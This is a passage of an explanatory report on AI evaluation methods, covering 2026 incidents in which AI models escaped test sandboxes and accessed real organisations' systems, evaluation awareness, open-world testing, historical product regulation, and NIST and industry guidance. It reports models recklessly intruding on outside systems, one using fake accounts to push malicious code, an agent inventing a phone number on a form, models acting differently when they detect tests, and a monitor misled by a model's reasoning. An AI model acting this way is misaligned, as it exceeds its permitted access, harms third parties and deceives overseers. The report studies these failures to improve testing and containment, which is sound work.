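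Larger trials would take longer, and trials are already slow. The biology study ended in August 2025, but its results came out the following February, when even the newest model in it was about six months old. Each trial also covers only one kind of work and one kind of user. A company that releases several models a year can't run a new laboratory trial for each, so it has to decide when an old result still applies.

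### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

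All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside firm. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. When the models couldn't find the flag inside the exercise, they searched outside it. In one case the real target had almost the same name as the fictional one. In another the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work.

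The models' behaviour was also a problem. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

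Part of the evidence came from replaying the records with small changes. In one record, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It interacted with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding proof that the business was real made almost no difference (67 per cent), but a notice on the system forbidding access lowered the figure to 23 per cent, and a forceful prohibition in the prompt lowered it to zero. These replays cover only a single record.

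Incidents prove that something can happen but give little idea of how often. The first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records, many from training and other kinds of test, found no further cases as serious. Seven such runs are now known, or about one per 69 million records. Few of the runs combined an open connection with an impossible task, so neither figure is the chance that a model will attack a real system under those conditions.

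Anthropic recreated that combination in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Those rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

Counts of incidents also depend on who looks for them. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and the two affected organisations it had reached by July hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

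### Rules for containing a test

Anthropic had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- Check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, with no connection by default except to the model itself.
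- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may mislead the model.
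- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Several layers are necessary because any one can fail. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the settings wouldn't have been enough. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

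Strict containment makes an evaluation less informative, because a sealed environment is less realistic and a prompt that sets careful limits doesn't show what a model would do for a user who sets none. Testers can find that out by leaving the limits out of a simulation, but only if the model treats the simulation as real.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

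*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of conversations and agent tasks drawn from both. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

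The mix of records made the task somewhat easier, because chats were more common among tests than among real examples. A model that called every chat a test and every agent task real would score about 60 per cent. The researchers asked the models directly whether each record was a test, so the scores measure what models can recognise, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

Some models say without being asked that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Such remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

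The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which such remarks made little difference. A correlation can't show that awareness causes refusals, because an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals for "this is a test" and changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. Outside testers usually lack the access needed to do this.

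The uncertainty already affects assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. In a separate UK AISI test, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or awareness of the test.

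Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Testers have a reason not to dismiss these results as a model playing along with a game, because in the real incidents Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion about the actual internet.

### Tests in the open world

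Researchers can make a test realistic by running it in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that researchers judge mainly by reading the record of what the agent did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human.

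In their first trial, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the forms, certificates and review process. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because the agent had made a mistake, losing track of where its login details were. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

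A pass mark would have hidden much of what happened. For example, the app's sound switch did nothing, and the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with its login details.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in a test. They argue that this matters little for capabilities, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed. But knowing about the test could still affect the agent's conduct. The researchers had also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Open-world evaluations therefore make capability results more realistic, but evaluation awareness remains a problem when measuring propensities.

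They are also hard to repeat or compare. With so few runs, luck can outweigh the difference between two models. The internet also changes between runs, and a later agent might find a description of the earlier test online. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the full records, the costs and every human intervention, so that outsiders can check the account even if they can't reproduce the run.

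These evaluations also give agents access to real services, which containment rules restrict. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agent on an isolated virtual machine, checked on it daily and left the final decision to publish to a person, but they found the invented phone number only when they reviewed the records later.

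## How aircraft, car and drug testing became standardised

Manufacturers once tested aircraft, cars and medicines however they liked, but these products must now meet legal standards before anyone can sell them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from such industries. Metrics must be relevant to real-world performance, researchers must refine them over time, and institutions must fund the work and enforce the results. One of the paper's examples of refinement is the thermometer. Early thermometers gave different readings, so their makers had to find a liquid that behaved reliably, and calibrating the instruments taught scientists more about temperature.

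### Aircraft

US aviation regulation began partly because the industry wanted it. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012), industry leaders urged the government to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes couldn't reach their commercial potential without federal action. The Act made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy and investigating accidents. Officials inspected their first aircraft that December, three weeks before they issued the first regulations. Anyone who failed to apply for a licence could be penalised $500.

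International rules made substandard aircraft harder to fly abroad. The Convention on International Civil Aviation (United Nations, 1948), signed in Chicago in 1944, requires countries to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet agreed minimum standards. If an aircraft fails part of a standard, its certificate must list every shortfall, and the aircraft needs permission from each foreign country it enters. A manufacturer could therefore lose foreign customers even if its own government was lenient.

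The convention also requires inquiries into serious accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization first adopted detailed rules for these inquiries in 1951. The current edition, *Annex 13* (2024), makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame. Investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. They also examine serious incidents, which differ from accidents "only in the result", so they can learn from near misses.

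The Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, shows why the industry needed such inquiries. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the British manufacturer tested a prototype fuselage at twice the normal cabin pressure, although the rules required only 1.33 times. It later put the same fuselage through 16,000 simulated flights before the metal cracked at a window corner. The company expected each aircraft to make only 10,000 flights, so the fuselage looked safe.

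In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the Italian island of Elba. De Havilland, its manufacturer, modified every part it suspected, and the fleet returned to service in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators then put a Comet that had been in service into a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it failed.

| Fuselage | Pressurised flights, real or simulated, before failure |
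|---|---|
| Prototype, after the high-pressure test | 16,000 |
| Comet tested in the water tank | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The high-pressure test had made the metal around the prototype's squarish windows more resistant to fatigue, but no Comet in service had been through that test. De Havilland had exceeded the strength requirement, but reusing the fuselage made its fatigue test misleading. The Comet lost its airworthiness certificate and did not return to airline service for four years. In 1956 British regulators began requiring fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

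Numerical targets for catastrophic failures came later. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how British officials arrived at the best-known one while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours.
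3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each one a limit of one per billion hours.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The target is partly a convention, since it rests on a rough estimate and a round number. Testing alone can't confirm such a low rate, as Butler and Finelli showed for software, so manufacturers combine the failure rates of individual parts. For example, two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Manufacturers must also check whether the parts are independent.

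The one-in-a-billion limit is an average-case claim, because it applies to the average probability per flight hour. The FAA pairs it with a rule closer to a worst-case claim. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely the failure, and show that it would not be catastrophic. Meeting the numerical target isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Regulators were slow to refine these principles. Britain had a "hazardous" category for Concorde, covering failures between major and catastrophic. The FAA did not add this category to its regulations until *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems.

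### Cars

Early road safety measures in the United States focused on drivers, with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and campaigners such as Ralph Nader drew attention to car design. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined safety to include protecting people in a crash, a quality now known as crashworthiness. It required the government to set minimum performance standards "in objective terms".

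Carmakers must certify that their own vehicles meet these standards and can't sell vehicles that don't. In 1966 the fine was up to $1,000 per vehicle, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations. For a company with 100,000 faulty cars, that cap came to $4 per car, so the ban on sales was the more serious penalty. The Act also required companies to report defects and officials to collect data on how a vehicle's design affected deaths and injuries.

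According to Weidinger and colleagues, monitoring by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. They also cite an NHTSA estimate that safety improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Nobody can count deaths that didn't happen, so the estimate is far less certain than such an exact number makes it seem. The definition of a safe car has kept changing. European regulators, for example, extended crashworthiness to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

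Since 1979 the US government has also run its own crash tests to inform buyers. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* dates the programme's five-star ratings to 1993. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the congressional watchdog, describes frontal, side and rollover tests on new models that officials expected to sell well or that had important design changes. NHTSA publishes its test procedures and reports. A company can still sell a car that gets a poor rating, but the rating may put buyers off.

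Buyers' interest gave carmakers a reason to improve. The Consumer Federation of America (2019), an advocacy group, recalls that companies which had fought the programme later advertised their star ratings. But it complains that the ratings now do little to distinguish one car from another. An AI benchmark has a similar problem when every leading model scores near the maximum.

A crash test shows how cars compare in one severe, repeatable situation. The frontal test is more violent than most real crashes, but some crashes are worse, so it supports neither an average-case claim nor a true worst-case claim. Only crash records can show how many lives better-rated cars save. Carmakers can also tune seat belts and airbags to the test speed, which may do little for people in slower crashes.

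### Drugs

Harvey Wiley, a US government chemist, spent several years in the early 1900s feeding suspect food additives to volunteers known as the Poison Squad. Weidinger and colleagues use his work to argue that long experiments need a central institution. They place the experiments at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and credit a 1938 law with creating the agency, but the experiments and the agency are both older than that law. The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but did not yet require them to show that it worked.

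That changed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where an FDA reviewer had held up its approval because she wanted better evidence of safety. Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which tightened the safety rules and also required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

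In a typical controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to the drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The agreed measure is the difference in average outcome between the groups. The drug company usually pays for the trial, and the FDA reviews the data. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company can't sell the drug for that use, even if it has spent years on the research.

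The FDA has usually wanted two successful trials. At the conventional threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only a 1-in-1,600 chance of appearing to work in both. Drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 had to meet the new standard too. Expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 of these products, and the agency eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective.

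A drug that works on average can still badly harm a few people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm after approval. Weidinger and colleagues describe how such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Reports from use can also improve later trials. After reports showed that some medical devices failed more often for certain racial groups, US officials issued guidance on including those groups in trials.

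### Laws that came before settled methods

The histories of aircraft, car and drug testing don't fit well with Apollo Research's sequence, modelled on aviation, in which law comes after a field has matured. The FAA adopted its numerical targets 56 years after the first US aviation law. Congress gave officials less than five months to issue the first car safety standards, told them to base these on existing standards, and asked for new and revised ones a year later. The FDA didn't set out in regulations what made a drug study "adequate and well-controlled" until 1970, eight years after the law required such studies.

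The early laws gave officials the power to keep products off the market and, in aviation and cars, a duty to learn from failures. They also gave officials a reason to improve their methods. Under the 1966 car safety Act, companies had 60 days to challenge in court a new standard that would harm them, so a vague test was a legal risk for the government. Apollo Research saw the prospect of such lawsuits as a reason to mature the science of AI evaluation first, but the car law suggests that the prospect of lawsuits can also help a science mature.

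These three cases, though, are successes chosen with hindsight. They show that binding rules can start with crude tests and improve, but they don't show how often early rules lock in a bad test.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An airliner has one main job, while developers deliberately make general-purpose AI open-ended. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to define what to measure. Drug regulation offers a partial answer, because the FDA approves each drug for stated uses even though doctors also prescribe drugs for others. An AI developer could similarly publish a tested failure rate for billing questions and make no claim about medical advice. But a doctor normally decides whether an unapproved use makes sense, whereas a chatbot's users can ask it almost anything without consulting anyone.

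People may also talk to the same chatbot for months, and harm can build up in ways a short test would miss. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

A harder problem is that leading AI models change within months, while an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA asks how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and sometimes a statement that the old assessment still applies is enough. That works because engineers can trace which systems a new part affects. Extra training may alter any part of an AI model's behaviour, so the developer has to repeat far more of the testing. Automated tests make this possible, but they take money and computing time. In 2022, running Stanford University's HELM benchmarks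 once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Trials with people are much slower, and neither AI developers nor drug companies have a quick substitute for them.

AI models also face adversaries, so a failure rate per hour of normal use is a poor guide to how they behave under deliberate misuse. Security testers deal with this by stating what resources they assume an attacker has and testing again when someone finds a new attack. AI testers can do the same, but this doesn't produce a stable failure rate like the one the FAA uses.

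Aviation's rule about single failures may be more useful here, because it doesn't depend on a probability. A developer could assume that an attacker gets past any one safeguard and then test whether the others prevent serious harm. The safeguards would have to be independent, but a prompt that works against a model may also work against a second model that monitors it.

Some AI models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. An airframe or a pill can't do this, but car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Observing AI models in real use can also reveal differences between test behaviour and ordinary behaviour. But Volkswagen's engineers had written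 the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and hold people responsible. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and inspecting its weights may not show how it will respond.

The three industries also learned much of what they know from deaths. For the most severe AI risks, near misses are a better source of evidence, and some occurred in 2026 when cybersecurity tests reached real systems. Anthropic investigated its own models' intrusions and later revised its view of why they had happened. An independent authority would investigate a comparable aviation incident under *Annex 13*. An equivalent authority for AI would need access to the developer's internal records and, to replay the events as Anthropic did, to the models themselves.

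## Evaluation guidance from standards bodies and industry groups

AI evaluators mostly rely on guidance, which is advice that anyone may follow or ignore. A voluntary standard is a specification that a standards body has adopted through its own process, and it binds a company only if a law or contract requires it. A conformity test checks whether a particular product meets a specification. Most of what governments wrote about AI evaluation in 2026 is guidance, much of it still in draft, so a company's claim to follow such a document doesn't mean its product has passed a conformity test.

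### NIST's draft on benchmarks

NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Evaluators elsewhere were still citing the initial draft in July. The practices are voluntary and follow the order of the work:

1. Define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it.
2. Design the test procedure, write the code, run the evaluation and look for bugs.
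3. Analyse the results, share the details and report only what they support.

The first stage most affects what a result means. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should write down the ability they want to measure and how people will use the result. They should also record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or by proxy.

In the second stage, NIST singles out internet access as an especially important choice. An agent with a web browser may find a public benchmark's answers online, which would make its score meaningless. But removing the browser from a product that normally has one makes the test less like real use. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using unpublished questions, if they have the resources to write them.

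In the third stage, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark. NIST's later report on statistical models, AI 800-3, helps them word their claims because it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions.

The draft says little about worst cases. Princeton University researchers quote one passage, which lists an emerging practice in which "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". According to Smith, NIST says automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Testing a model against an attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal is not a stable task, because the requests keep changing.

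### The Network's rules for evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guide on NIST's draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the Network's first. The guide is intended for third-party evaluators, who test models they didn't develop and often have small budgets.

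Evaluators should first write down why they are testing. They should then define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the construct's parts separately. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a model is good at legal research. The evaluator might define this as finding the court decisions that govern a question, exclude drafting arguments, and score searching for cases separately from reading them. If the two were scored together, a model that reads well but searches badly could get the same score as one with the opposite fault.

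Evaluators should next survey existing benchmarks. For each one, they should read some of the questions themselves where they can, check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and consider whether the questions have leaked into training data. They should also decide deliberately whether to automate the marking, because the Network warns that automation favours qualities a machine can easily score over the ones people care about. If a language model does the marking, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its marks with human judgements.

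Evaluators should always grade every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts. They should keep a prompt constant to test whether it suits several models, and adapt it to each model to find out what that model can do.

The most specific rules are about elicitation. Evaluators should divide the benchmark into three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
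| Tuning | 70 to 80 per cent of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30 per cent of items | The final, reported score |

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is reporting results on the same data used for tuning. Chance partly determines which setup scores highest on that data, so the top score tends to be too high. For example, a model's score on a 100-item test might vary from run to run with a standard error of 2.2 points. An evaluator who tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the highest score would then overstate the model's performance by about 4 points on average.

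The split makes the accuracy estimate less precise, a drawback the guide doesn't spell out. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and a quarter of them is about 50. For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the margin of error for generalised accuracy is about 6 points with all 198 questions and 13 points with 50. The Network does say that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to tune on a different but similar one.

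Evaluators should record every change they make to the procedure, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and dropped, so that a reader can see whether a score came from the first prompt tried or the fiftieth. They should number the versions of a test so that nobody compares scores from before and after a design change. Finally, they should note which company ran the model and whether its safeguards were on, since refusals can lower a score.

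### What the Network left out

The guide covers only automated evaluations that already exist, and most of these measure capabilities. Several other kinds of test are out of scope, and each supports claims that an automated benchmark can't:

| Excluded | Further reading the guide gives | Claim that needs this kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | None | How hard an attacker has to work to make the model fail |
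| Agent evaluations | NIST's draft, METR's protocol and two research papers | What the model can do with tools over many steps |
| Propensity evaluations | None | How often the model misbehaves when it could behave well |
| Uplift studies | Suggestions from RAND | How much the model helps people do a task |
| Open-world evaluations | The paper by Kapoor and colleagues | Whether an agent can finish a messy task in a real setting |

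The Network focuses on automated tests for practical reasons. They are inexpensive to run at scale, apply in the same way to different models, and will probably be among the first that a new evaluator runs. Agent evaluations raise extra problems, such as designing scaffolds and sealed environments, that other documents cover in more depth. The Network says it may cover the excluded areas in future publications. It gives no separate reason for leaving out red-teaming or propensity tests, and it also excludes refusal tests, even though evaluators can automate them.

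An evaluator could follow every rule in the guide and still have no basis for a worst-case claim about safety, because such a claim requires searching for inputs that make the model fail, and the guide doesn't include that search. The guide mentions "worst-case statistics for risk assessment" as an alternative to average accuracy, but the lowest result on a fixed set of questions shows only the model's worst performance on those questions.

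It helps more with estimating the upper limit of a capability. Evaluators can adjust prompts, reduce refusals and increase the amount of reasoning until the score stops improving. Without guidance on scaffolds, though, they measure the limit only for a model that answers questions. The same model may achieve far more as an agent with tools, and severe risks such as cyberattacks depend largely on what agents can do.

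Organisations that are new to evaluation can reasonably start with simple tests. But a government department that hires an evaluator who follows international best practice may wrongly assume that somebody has tried to make the model fail.

Other documents have begun to fill the gaps. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on propensity tests, covering both harmful requests and innocent ones that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. It says that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. In November, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the US government's term for AI.

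The Network's guide also leaves out how to interpret results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), covers some of this. ISED says evaluators should state the purpose of a test, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any relationship with the model's developer. They should withhold dangerous questions and working attack methods from the public, but may give them to the developer or trusted government bodies. ISED also thinks evaluators need to keep a large proportion of their test items secret, because developers can use even a few published items to generate similar training data.

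### Blind tests and tests made to order

The blind tests that NIST launched in July 2026 use this kind of secrecy. NIST's road map (NIST, 2026) describes two groups of volunteers in the programme, which is called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme opened with three tests and results from one model. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests.

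Hiding the test data deals well with leaked answers, and a neutral host removes the temptation for a developer to report only its best run. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors. Researchers could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks only because the tasks were public. With AITE, the data provider and NIST have to catch such mistakes themselves. PYMNTS reports that any model able to work with the programme's software interface may enter, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away.

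NIST's other new project takes nearly the opposite approach. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method by which an organisation designs a test for its own needs. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation goes through four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: decide what it needs to know.
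2. Define and construct: choose what to measure and build the tests.
3. Apply and measure: run them.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: combine the evidence and question it.

The tests consist of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks", each tied to a concept the organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital with a booking chatbot might hold one event in which patients make ordinary appointments and another in which staff try to access someone else's records. The first would provide evidence for an average-case claim and the second for a claim about misuse, and the hospital could keep the two results separate.

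Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. A test designed for one hospital should suit it better than a public benchmark does, but its results can't easily be compared with another hospital's. An organisation can also design an easy test for itself. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the aim should not be to show that a system has "passed TEVV", since a passing score may give false confidence. NIST has taken the same position with ARIA, an earlier project that combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA's plan rules out certification.

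### From a "zero draft" to a standard

In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and guidance from NIST does not become a formal standard by itself. Committees can take years to agree on a text, so in March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the process. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a "zero draft", a complete text for a committee to start from. NIST (2025) plans to submit the final version to a private-sector standards body, which can choose whether to develop it into a voluntary consensus standard.

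NIST says it is producing documents on two of the four topics it first offered, the testing of AI systems and public documentation of models and datasets. The testing outline, released in 2025, is meant as a general framework to be used alongside international standards on AI testing and to help practitioners choose methods for a particular system. The documentation draft is further along. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the first document from the pilot, released in July 2026 with comments due by 16 September.

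The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, used its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to welcome NIST's effort. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face praised NIST for not prescribing methods in a fast-changing field, but objected that the outline treated evaluation only as a matter of TEVV. The company wanted more varied evaluation teams, reports from affected communities and machine-readable results.

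Guidance that doesn't prescribe methods is easier to agree on at first, but it makes checking conformity harder later. An auditor can check whether a company ran each test item five times, but it is much harder to check whether the company chose "appropriate" methods. ISED, on the other hand, is concerned that rigid standards could encourage developers to game them or discourage better methods.

### AILuminate and STREAM

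MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, has come closer to a conformity test with AILuminate, a benchmark that gives chatbots a safety grade. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0, which was released in December 2024. The official test sends a system about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models then judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

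For most of the grades, MLCommons compares the system with a reference built from the results of the safest small open-weight models it tried. The last column uses an illustrative figure of 2 per cent for how often the reference breaks the rules.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | With a 2 per cent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
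| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models of the time, which may or may not be safe enough for a children's tutor. The top grade has an absolute limit, but at that level judging errors can affect the grade as much as the system's behavior does. If the judges wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000, a system that never broke the rules would score on the border between "excellent" and "very good".

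The grade is an average over the benchmark's prompts. Version 1.0 used single prompts without tricks for getting round safeguards, so it doesn't support a worst-case claim. In October 2025 MLCommons published a preliminary second benchmark that measures how much a system's safety drops when prompts include such tricks. Reporting the two results separately is better than averaging them, because buyers can use the drop to judge how much the safeguards depend on users behaving well.

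McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should disclose how a test relates to a threat, how they built and marked it, how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, how people or other models performed, and how the results affected the developer's decision. STREAM comes with a three-page template, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which tests to run.

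Better reporting would have helped outsiders judge gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not publish its "High" thresholds. But a developer can report a weak test in full. A report that follows STREAM lets readers with the right expertise notice the weakness. STREAM is a standard only in the loose sense, because developers can use it without a standards body adopting it.

### Reliability, discrimination and who decides

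In their comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers ask NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside capability. They want it to become a fifth principle for designing a test, after comparability, external validity, cost control and getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators would use the methods of Rabanser and colleagues, such as repeated runs and reworded instructions, and report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. They would also say whether a result applies to an agent that a person supervises or to one that acts alone.

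The proposal suits companies that want to deploy an agent. It matters less for testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because a single success shows that it can. NIST does not seem to have replied publicly, and it said in January that it did not plan to publish the comments. The Network's guide, which came out four months after Princeton's comment, refers evaluators of agents to the same researchers' work. For other tests, it recommends running several trials per item but weighing them against the budget. NIST's draft had taken the same approach, and Princeton had objected to it.

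Civil-rights groups complained instead that a careful evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody made finding it an objective. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, concludes that the highest-stakes decision is what to measure. In the trial, staff who read the raw data also found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scorer had missed.

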